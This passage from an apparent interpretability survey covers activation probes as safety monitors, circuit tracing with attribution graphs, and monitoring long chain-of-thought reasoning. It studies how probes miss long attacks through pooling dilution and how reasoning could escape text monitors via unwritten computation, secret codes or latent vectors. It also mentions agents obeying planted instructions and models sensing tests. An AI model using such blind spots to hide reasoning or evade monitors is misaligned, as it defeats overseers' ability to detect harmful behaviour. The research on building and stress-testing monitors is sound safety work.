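On short attacks, all six probes missed between 8% and 14%, so the large differences appear only with length.

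The probes in the first two rows train in the same way and differ only in how they pool scores at test time. On other datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probes did much worse than ordinary logistic regression, probably because the training settings suited larger probes. But poor training can't explain why changing the pooling rule cut the misses from 99.1% to 1.7%.

When a prompt began with the harmful request, the causal mask ensured that the request's tokens had the same scores as they would in a short prompt. So when a probe caught such a request on its own but missed it with code added afterwards, pooling alone caused the miss.

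The probe in the fourth row makes the opposite error. It was trained with softmax weights, but at test time each of its heads took the highest value at any token. It missed no long attacks but flagged 357 of the 812 benign prompts (44%). Another maximum-based probe, with 20 heads, flagged 82% of them. A monitor that flags most long prompts will catch most long attacks, so its low miss rate is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from benign prompts. Maximum-based probes also varied widely between training runs, so new runs might give quite different false positive rates.

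The selected design has ten heads and computes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens:

v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, with j running over the ten tokens up to t

It then takes the highest v̄ₜ. The sum over the whole prompt that normalises the attention weights cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Within a window, a token's weight therefore depends only on that token and its nine neighbours, however long the prompt is. This removes the dilution, and averaging within the window makes an accidental high score at one token less harmful than it would be with a plain maximum.

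Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the cheaper method's false positive rate of 1.2% would mean about 120 false alarms for every real attack. Kramár and colleagues recommend passing a probe's uncertain cases to a language model for a second check.

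An automated search that started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs also led to pooling by maxima. Its best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long benign prompts. But the search used some long prompts to compare designs, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts alone.

### Choosing a rule for the evidence

Taking the maximum of the token scores suits text where the evidence is in a few tokens, while taking the mean suits text where it is spread out. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the mean, softmax and attention probes did best overall. The two maximum-based probes nearly matched them on a set of medical dialogues, where the stakes may have depended on particular words. For long hallucinated answers, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* found the maximum clearly better than the mean on Llama 3.1 8B but no better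 on Llama 3.3 70B.

When the monitor has to decide also matters. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four pooling rules for detecting harmful responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Given the complete response, the mean had an AUROC of 0.982, the last token 0.972, rolling means 0.971 and attention 0.965. These differences are small, and two language models that read the text scored higher, at about 0.995.

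The probes differed much more when they scored each response as the model wrote it and raised an alarm at the first score above a threshold. Probes that used a rolling mean caught 91% of harmful responses and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The mean probe caught the same share but flagged 8.1% of safe responses. The last-token probe caught only 62% and flagged 14.5% of safe responses, perhaps because a token in the middle of a sentence is a poor basis for judging a response. A rule that does well on finished texts may therefore do badly at stopping a response early.

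### How much the original activations add

A monitor could also save the text and later run it through the same model again, or through another model, instead of reading the original activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured what would be lost.

In Oldfield and colleagues' main task, a model read an anecdote and decided whether its writer was in the wrong, answering A or B without written reasoning. The prompt included a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong". They also ran each prompt without the hint. They kept the cases in which the model's answer to the hinted prompt matched the hint. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

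The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the model had answered. It then processed a question about the answer while attending to the stored keys and values from every earlier position and layer. This design doesn't require choosing a layer, position or pooling method, so a poor choice of these couldn't explain a low score.

Separate monitors were trained and tested on four versions of each exchange, always with the label from the original run. The first version was the original, the second put the same text into a single message with tags around each part, the third added a system prompt calling it a replay, and the fourth paraphrased the anecdote. The last column gives a baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer in the original run.

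| Model | Original | Single message | System prompt added | Paraphrased | Preference for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The original computation outperformed the best altered version by at most 0.014 AUROC, and for Gemma 4 12B the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. In a second task, the model reviewed a code change that came with a planted instruction to accept it. The original again outperformed all three altered versions, beating the best of them by about 0.01. For Gemma 4 12B, the simple preference baseline scored slightly higher than any trained monitor on this task, though that difference could be due to chance.

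Paraphrasing lost more, partly because it changed the model's behaviour. For 13% to 17% of the test examples, the model's answer without the hint differed between the two wordings. Even a monitor that was perfectly accurate about the paraphrased run would get those examples wrong.

The original activations helped most on those same examples. Every method did worse on them, but monitors with the original computation had the highest average score in all four models, often by a larger margin than on the other examples. The preference baseline lost up to 0.275 AUROC. When a small change of wording can change an answer, the meaning of the text doesn't fully determine that answer, and the activations seem to contain some of the missing information.

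These results suggest that useful monitors can still be trained after the original activations are lost, if the exact text survives. In a check on Qwen3-14B, monitors trained on an exact replay of the tokens did almost as well as those trained on the original run. The results don't cover long tasks or written reasoning, and an ordinary probe that reads one layer might gain more or less from the original activations.

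### Three reasons for a missed feature

A low score from a monitor can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Pattern in the scores | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling diluted the feature | high at some tokens, low overall | add irrelevant text after the passage | another pooling rule |
| The model computed it at another position | low where the probe reads | train new probes at other positions | move the probe |
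| The model never computed it | low at every position and layer | ask about it after the text | a different monitor, or a question in the prompt |

Dilution is the easiest to check because the check needs no new training. For a mean-pooled linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average vector, and the token scores also provide a map over the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such maps to show which tokens its probes respond to. A researcher can measure dilution by adding harmless text after the relevant passage. The causal mask keeps the passage's activations the same, so any fall in its contribution to the pooled score must come from pooling.

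Adding harmless text before the passage is a different test, because the passage can attend to it. If the scores at the passage's tokens fall, the loss has occurred inside the model. Those scores may also hold steady while a later position receives less information from the passage. *LongGuard* (2026) measured this in six guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler extended the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention from the deciding token to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Replacing the filler with copies of the unsafe passage raised attention to unsafe text, so length alone did not cause the drop. In such a case, a probe at the deciding token could miss the passage even if a probe at the passage's own tokens would find it.

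Testing for a feature at several kinds of position requires a separate probe for each, because the model may represent the feature along a different direction at each one. These positions could include the last word of the relevant passage, its full stop, the end-of-turn token and the last token of the prompt. All the probes should use the same labels and the same division into training and test examples. An attention probe can suggest positions to test, because its weights show which tokens contributed most to its output.

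Showing that a model never computed a feature is much harder. Every probe might fail because the training set is too small or the feature has a form the probe can't decode. Planting a signal helps rule out a broken method. Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to the residual stream at the answer token, with a plus or minus sign unrelated to the text. Their monitors learned to identify the sign, which confirmed that they could detect information found only in the activations.

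The next step is to add a question about the feature to the end of the text, which leaves all the earlier activations unchanged. If no probe could find the feature before the question but the model answers correctly, the model probably can compute the feature but didn't do so unprompted. If the model answers incorrectly, it may be unable to compute the feature. Neither result is proof, because a feature in an unfamiliar form would look the same as an absent one.

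### Probes that learn the feature themselves

The opposite mistake, which pooling makes easier, is to credit the model with something the probe computed from the words. At the embedding layer, each vector depends mainly on its own token, so a mean-pooled linear probe just averages a learned weight for each word. This bag-of-words classifier could detect angry reviews from a list of angry words without the model computing anything.

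The most useful control is therefore a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) trains a bag-of-words classifier on the same examples as its probe, to separate what the probe gains from training from what it gains from activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses sequences of three to five characters instead of words. Even if a probe beats these classifiers, a stronger text-only model might match it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses a stronger baseline that combines word statistics with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, then checks whether adding activations improves the prediction.

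McKenzie and colleagues dealt with part of the problem before training by using a bag-of-words classifier to find and remove examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial".

Training a probe on shuffled labels is a good check for leaks between the training and test data, but it can't rule out that the original probe relies entirely on words. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe trained on shuffled labels got 48.75% right, about what guessing would give. Shuffling also breaks the link between labels and words, so a probe that relied entirely on words would do no better than guessing either.

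Other controls limit what the probe can learn. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a random-label control task like those described earlier. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) replaces the activations with random ones, which should make accuracy collapse. It also tests the probe on fewer dimensions. If accuracy stays high then, the probe probably isn't doing complicated computation of its own. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compresses its activations to 64 random combinations, and notes that this is not a chance baseline because the combinations still contain information from the original activations.

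Passing all these controls shows that a feature is readable, but not that the model uses it. The common test of use is to ablate the probe's direction, but *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that the information remains along other directions, so an unchanged output isn't evidence that the model ignores the feature. The paper recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the output. When it erased a whole subspace, so that no linear probe it could fit still worked, the models did depend on the erased information. In every pretrained model it tested, the layer where the probe scored best differed from the layer where ablating its direction did the most damage.

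## Tracing circuits across tokens

A probe can show that a feature is readable at a token, but not which earlier tokens it came from. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to work out how the feature got there on a single prompt. They break the model's computation into features at particular positions and build an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to later ones.

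### How to build an attribution graph

The MLPs are the first obstacle, because their nonlinearity makes it hard to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace them with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few features:

MLP(x) ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the residual stream. Most activations are zero. Their largest transcoders averaged 88 active features per token in an 18-layer research model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their transcoders are cross-layer, meaning that each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

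When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with all its MLPs replaced by transcoder features, its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. So when they study a single prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors as error nodes, which affect later features but are unexplained. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

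With these fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how much each unit of s adds to the input of t through attention heads and residual connections, without passing through another feature. The other nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Each node has a position, so a feature that is active at two tokens appears twice.

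### From Dallas to Austin

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of this method. One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The table lists the main features they labelled in the graph, with the start token at position 0.

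| Position | Token | Features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | capital | capital | 1 to 15 |
| 7 | state | state | 0 and 6 |
| 9 | Dallas | Texas | 4 to 20 |
| 10 | is | say a capital city | 7 to 21 |

Because of the causal mask, the features at "capital" and "state" can't depend on which city comes later. "Dallas" is the first position where the model can work out the state. The model could in principle work out the answer there too, since "capital" and "state" are both earlier in the prompt. But in the labelled graph, the features that favour a capital city are at "is", which also has a copy of one Texas feature in layer 20.

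To test this, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. They did this in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. (The chart with these figures words the prompt slightly differently, as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

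In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, as the graph predicted. They also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route. But this example is one of their successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

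### The same sum over paths

The weight wₛₜ adds up every path from s to t that avoids other features. At each layer, a path either stays where it is, through the residual connection, or moves from position j to position i through a head h. Staying leaves the vector unchanged, and moving multiplies it by αᵢⱼʰOₕVₕ. Ameisen and colleagues write the total effect of one position's residual stream on another's as

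J = Σ (product of the steps along the path), with the sum running over all paths

The sensitivity bound for causal attention sums over the same routes with the same attention weights. To get from J to the bound, we replace each matrix with its size. If v caps the size of every OₕVₕ, one layer can change the effect of position j on position i by at most

v · Σₕ αᵢⱼʰ + δᵢⱼ

which is the edge weight in the version of the bound for several heads, up to a constant.

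Unlike the bound, the graph keeps the sign and direction of each contribution. If one path adds 0.5 to a feature's input and another subtracts 0.4, the edge in the graph is 0.1, while the bound allows for 0.9. The bound also continues through the MLPs, while the graph stops at each MLP and starts new edges from the features there. The graph is therefore much more informative about what reached a token on a particular prompt.

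Neither calculation explains why a head attended to one token instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, which is correct but not very helpful, because the edges don't show how the model selected that token. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

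A word may seem irrelevant in the graph if it matters only by changing attention patterns. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues the acronym with "DAG". "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend.

### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap with QK attributions, named after the query and key matrices. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend linearly on the residual stream. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

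qᵢ·kⱼ = Σₜ Σₛ aₜaₛ (Qvₜ)·(Kvₛ) + terms for biases and errors

Here t indexes the features at the attending position i, s indexes the features at the earlier position j, and vₜ and vₛ are their directions. A large positive term means that this pair of features makes i attend more to j.

To use this in a graph, they also need to know which heads carry each edge. That is difficult with transcoders because the features may be many layers apart. With 32 heads per layer, each layer offers 33 choices, including the residual connection. Five layers give about 39 million possible sequences, even before counting the positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The contribution of head h to the edge from s to t is then

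aₛaₜ (vₜ·OₕVₕvₛ) αᵢⱼʰ

The disadvantage is that these edges have to pass through the original MLPs, so they are no longer exactly linear and may not hold for other prompts.

In the Aunt Sally example, this method recovers two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because first-name features in the query match title features in the key. These heads copy the title forward, so the position at "Sally" now represents the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", the query features in other heads match key features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so these heads attend to "Sally" and copy the name.

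Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the heads compute their attention scores. They did this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, chosen for their large contributions. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The values the heads could copy from "Sally" stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the features affected the answer by directing attention.

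But how much attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. In a longer text, the same pairs of features could give a token the same score but a much smaller share of the attention. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at other positions, but they have no automatic way to find which of those scores matter most.

### Other ways to break down attention

An earlier method needs no trained features. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used singular value decomposition to split each attention score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms. Their 256 prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". After they removed the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less, typically 20 or fewer remained, and often only two or three. They could trace these terms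 back to the earlier heads that produced them, but a researcher still has to work out what the terms mean.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead starts from a known property and compares query-key pairs that match on it with pairs that don't. The method measures how queries and keys vary together in each group, then subtracts one result from the other so that the effects of other properties cancel. The largest singular vectors of the difference show which directions the head uses to match the property. The derivation uses a simplified model in which the keys contain none of the information that the head will move. In language models, the method identified directions for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together, and attributed attention scores to these directions. Unlike QK attributions, it requires researchers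 to choose the property in advance.

A model may spread one operation over several heads, a problem that multitoken transcoders address. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe them in *Progress on Attention* as networks whose features become active at one token and have their effect at another. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a learned combination of the patterns of all the heads in the layer. They trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they limited each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

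This suggests that many of the operations that move information between tokens are spread across several heads. If so, a search for the single head that moved a feature may fail even when the feature did move. Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They also take the original attention patterns as given, so their features show what moved but not why a head attended where it did.

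Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the attention layer with many simple heads, only a few of which are active at each token. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace the attention and MLP in every layer of a two-layer model, and recovered a clear circuit for repeating an earlier pattern. The model was too small to show much other interesting behaviour.

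The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built such complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that a Lorsa node in these graphs comes with the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) uses the Dallas prompt to illustrate the new graphs but doesn't measure how faithful they are to the original model.

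All the earlier methods in this section either train extra networks or focus on attention scores. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita introduced information flow routes, a method that works backwards from a prediction through the original model and estimates how much each component contributed. It doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions, and it follows only the values that attention heads move.

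*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) extends this idea with a method called UNPACK. It divides credit for a prediction among the components that produced it, then among the components that influenced those, until all the credit reaches the input tokens. The credit can be negative, and it can pass through queries and keys as well as values. The method needs only one run of the model and no gradients, interventions or extra training.

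They tested the method on 100 prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". In GPT-2 small, the right name got the most credit on 97% of the prompts, but this isn't strong evidence by itself because any method that detects copying would do well. Better evidence is that the first "Bob" kept strong credit while the second lost it. This fits earlier intervention experiments, in which the repeated name caused the model to suppress "Bob" as an answer. The difference disappeared when no name was repeated, and the same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Still, this is a single task with a known circuit, and there are several reasonable ways to divide the credit, six of which Chen and colleagues compare.

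### Sinks, weak routes and pruning

Attribution graphs handle attention sinks well in one respect, because an edge depends on the value vector as well as the attention weight. If the start token gets 90% of a head's attention but has a tiny value vector, its edge is weak. Methods that rely on attention weights alone can give sinks too much credit. In the basic version of UNPACK, the later steps split a head's credit in proportion to attention weight, so a sink with 90% of the attention would get 90% of the credit. One variant corrects for this by also using how much each value contributes to the head's output.

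However, a sink can hide a cause. If a feature makes a head attend to the start token instead of the previous word, the head adds almost nothing, and its missing contribution may change the answer. With frozen attention, the graph has no edge for this effect. QK attributions could reveal it if researchers included the sink among the positions they examine. Franco and Crovella excluded attention to the first token, so their traces can't show why a head was inactive.

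Many weak routes together can matter more than one strong edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measured how many routes an edge can involve by comparing GPT-2 with a version trained further to use fewer attention connections. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of an attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Over ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. An edge that looks like a single strong connection in an ordinary model may therefore be the sum of many small ones. However, the extra training may have changed how the model does the task, so the simpler circuit isn't necessarily the one in the original.

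Researchers can't read a full graph, which may have millions of edges, so they prune it. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They rank the nodes by their influence on the prediction, keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total, and then prune the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The next table shows how pruning affects one graph for an acronym. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph explains, with pruned nodes counted as unexplained.

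| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can remove an entire source of information. Suppose eight nodes each have 10% of the influence and 200 others each have 0.1%. Keeping 80% of the influence retains the eight and removes the 200, even though the 200 together have twice the influence of any node that remains. If those 200 are all at one token, the pruned graph may not show that this token mattered. They might instead be spread over a long document, with each sentence contributing a little to an overall impression.

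Summing the influence at each position before pruning would help with the first case, and summing it over sentences or paragraphs would help with the second. *ADAG* (2026) does something similar for individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It measures the fraction of each neuron's input that comes from the k preceding tokens, excluding the start token.

### What happens as prompts get longer

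Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The completeness score counts partial explanations. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths to the prediction that start from the input tokens rather than from an error node.

The replacement score is the chance that a random walk back from the prediction ends at a token embedding rather than an error node. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, choosing stronger edges more often. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the average path was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If each step had an 80% chance of avoiding an error node, paths of those lengths would avoid errors about 60% and 44% of the time. On another prompt, the two types had almost the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

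Later results also show that the replacement score is more sensitive than completeness. When *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact in a model but kept the old transcoder, the median replacement score on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changed how a transcoder distributes its active features between layers, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 across 100 prompts.

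We would expect the replacement score to fall if a long prompt makes a model pass information through more intermediate features, but it needn't change if the model can still fetch the information directly. The closest measurement comes from *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which built graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Both scores rose with length. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that token embeddings may account for a smaller share of the influence, but it didn't test either explanation.

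That result is encouraging, but each feature in those graphs summarises a whole turn, so the result doesn't show whether a graph with separate nodes for every token would also explain more of a longer prompt. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for per-token graphs, probably because the graphs quickly become too large. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so the number of possible edges grows with its square. At 235 features per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 235,000 feature nodes and an edge matrix with 55 billion entries. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which used attribution graphs to judge whether generated code was correct, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 features.

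For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph gradually, starting from the prediction and exploring the most influential nodes first. They count unexplored nodes as errors. Completeness therefore depends on the length of the search as well as the quality of the transcoder, and a fair comparison across prompt lengths would have to report both. The search also favours strong edges, so it could miss evidence spread thinly over a long text.

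### Testing a route

A graph can establish that, with the attention weights held fixed, certain features at certain tokens contributed to a prediction in the replacement model, so it is a good source of hypotheses about the original model. A graph can also trace back from the score of a linear probe instead of a predicted word, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does. This tracing helps to show how a feature became readable where the probe found it, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature afterwards.

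An edge from a token also doesn't mean that the token contained the feature at the other end. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases, the features representing the verdict received strong input from "banana". But "banana" comes before the colour, so the causal mask prevents its vector from containing a verdict. Different heads attended to "banana" in the two cases, some when the colour matched the fruit and others when it didn't. A probe for the verdict at "banana" would therefore fail, despite the strong edge from that token.

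Many of the published tests are weaker than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen when they suppressed features to check their graphs. They point out that this almost guarantees the direct effects, so the real test is whether the indirect effects also occur. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. In a broader comparison of the replacement model with the original, the effects of a change were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that predictions from models with transcoders in place of MLPs differed more from the original model's than did predictions from models built from a small selection of the original neurons.

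Different claims about a route need different interventions in the original model:

| Claim | Intervention | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature at token j affects the answer | patch the feature at j and let attention change | the answer changes |
| Token i receives the feature directly from j | replace only the values that i receives from j | the feature at i changes |
| The feature makes i attend to j | change the feature only in the key at j | attention from i to j changes |

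Patching at the position is the most general of these tests, but it can't distinguish a direct route from one that passes through other tokens. We need to block or replace the attention edge to tell these apart. Replacing the values is cleaner than setting the attention weight to zero, because the softmax would otherwise move that attention to other tokens.

In the Dallas prompt, "is" comes immediately after "Dallas", so no other token can relay information between them. Blocking the attention edge between them only in some layers could help show whether the model uses the Texas features at "Dallas". If it does, blocking the edge after those features have formed should do more damage than blocking it before. Blocking it in every layer would be uninformative, because that would inevitably remove the city from the final vector. In the wording "The state containing Dallas has its capital in",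 three tokens come between "Dallas" and the final "in", so blocking the edge from "Dallas" to "in" could also show whether one of them passes the information on.

A model may have used an edge in the original run even if blocking that edge doesn't change the answer. Kamath and colleagues found signs that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads start attending to it instead. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. The test is therefore worth running twice, once with the other heads' attention frozen and once with it free to change. If blocking the edge changes the answer only when the other heads are frozen, the model used that edge but had another route available.

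## Monitoring long reasoning and long contexts

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and agents work through many steps of commands, files and tool results. Every token a model writes adds a position to the attention graph, so a monitor has to choose where to read while the text is still growing. Some systems also discard earlier text as they go.

### What a written token adds

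Suppose a model has to decide whether most of 201 reviews are positive. Without reasoning, it has to combine all 201 by the time it reaches the final position. If it writes a running count instead, each new count depends only on the previous count and the next review.

When a model writes down a count, it turns the result into a discrete token. A token carries only about 17 bits, so it leaves out most of the information in the vector that produced it, but it records the count exactly.

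Writing out an intermediate result also lets the model use its full depth again. In a model with 32 layers, later positions can use a result from layer 30 only in the last two layers. Once the model has written the result as a token, the result enters the next position at the embedding, and all 32 layers can work on it.

Each new token also has its own column of activations, and later tokens can attend to what the model computes there. The activations at the word "Wait" in the middle of a proof could hold a partial result that appears nowhere in the text. The text so far and the model's weights fully determine these activations, but a person can't work them out by reading the text.

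### How many tokens a problem needs

Schnabel and colleagues extended BAPO, their model of limited bandwidth, to written reasoning. The same BAPO runs repeatedly on the input plus everything it has written, until it writes a halt symbol. They proved that a BAPO with a bandwidth of two bits and three attended tokens, written (2, 3), can solve any yes-or-no problem that a computer program can decide, up to any chosen input length, if it can write enough tokens.

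In the proof, the BAPO simulates a Turing machine, a simple formal computer that reads and changes one cell of a tape at a time. After each step, the BAPO writes out the machine's whole tape and state. Most of each new copy repeats the previous one, so each symbol depends on only a few earlier symbols.

This can take a very large number of tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues compared ways to solve MAJORITY, the problem of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. For a string of length n, imitating a machine with one head takes on the order of n³ tokens, imitating one with two heads takes n², and counting directly in binary takes n log n. Ignoring constants, that is 8 million, 40,000 and about 1,500 tokens for a string of length 200.

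Real reasoning models also needed a lot of text. Schnabel and colleagues found that o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did extremely well on the hard problems when they could reason without a limit, sometimes using over 10,000 tokens. Models without built-in reasoning improved only modestly when asked to reason in about 250 words.

Tomlinson and colleagues then proved how many tokens a BAPO with fixed bandwidth must write. The table leaves out constants, and its last column uses their corrected version of BAPO.

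| Problem | Tokens needed | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY, n items | n | n log n |
| MATCH3, n numbers | n | n |
| REACHABILITY, n nodes and m links | m | n² |

The proofs of the lower bounds use two inputs with opposite answers for which the BAPO receives the same bits and the same attended tokens at every step. The BAPO therefore writes the same chain of thought for both and gets one of them wrong. Such a pair exists whenever the chain is too short relative to the input.

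Some BAPO-hard problems don't need a long chain of thought. For example, following k pointers through a list from one starting entry takes only k written tokens, however long the list is, even though the problem is BAPO-hard when k grows with the list's length.

In the experiments, GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly linearly with input size on all three problems in the table. On easy problems, it was far lower and often levelled off. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on MAJORITY and MATCH3 with 101 items, but its accuracy on MAJORITY still fell to about 75% on the larger inputs.

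Tomlinson and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer. On MATCH3 and REACHABILITY, 50 or 100 words of reasoning only partly restored its accuracy at the largest size, while 200 words made it nearly perfect. On MAJORITY, it often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total. So a model may fail to use a workable method even when the prompt describes it.

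### Whether hard reasoning has to appear in the text

Monitoring would be much easier if a model could do hard reasoning only by writing it down. The (2, 3) theorem proves that writing steps is enough, but not that it is necessary. The lower bounds come closer to showing that it is necessary, but they hold only for a fixed bandwidth and long enough inputs. For example, a model that can reliably pass 8 bits across every cut could solve MAJORITY for 200 items without writing anything.

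Researchers therefore need to measure how much each model can do without writing out its reasoning, and this ability seems to be increasing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

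Much of what a monitor looks for isn't hard in this sense. An agent that obeys an instruction planted in a file only needs to attend to one short passage, and a suspicion that the task is a test might take a single bit to represent. The lower bounds give no reason to expect either to appear in the text.

A lower bound on the number of tokens a model must write doesn't guarantee that anyone else can read them. If we replace the intermediate symbols in a chain that solves a problem with a secret one-to-one code, a BAPO can still solve it with the same bandwidth and number of tokens. Its functions can compute anything, so they can decode the symbols. Training on human text is a better reason to expect readable steps, but it doesn't guarantee them either.

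Some experimental models reason by feeding a vector back in as the next input instead of writing text, so the 17-bit limit doesn't apply. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) trained linear probes to detect misaligned reasoning in a model that uses six such vectors. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% at the first vector to 58.3%, near chance, at the sixth. The paper suggests that the later vectors converged because the misaligned and ordinary states led to identical outputs. A monitor that read only the last vector would have missed nearly all of the signal.

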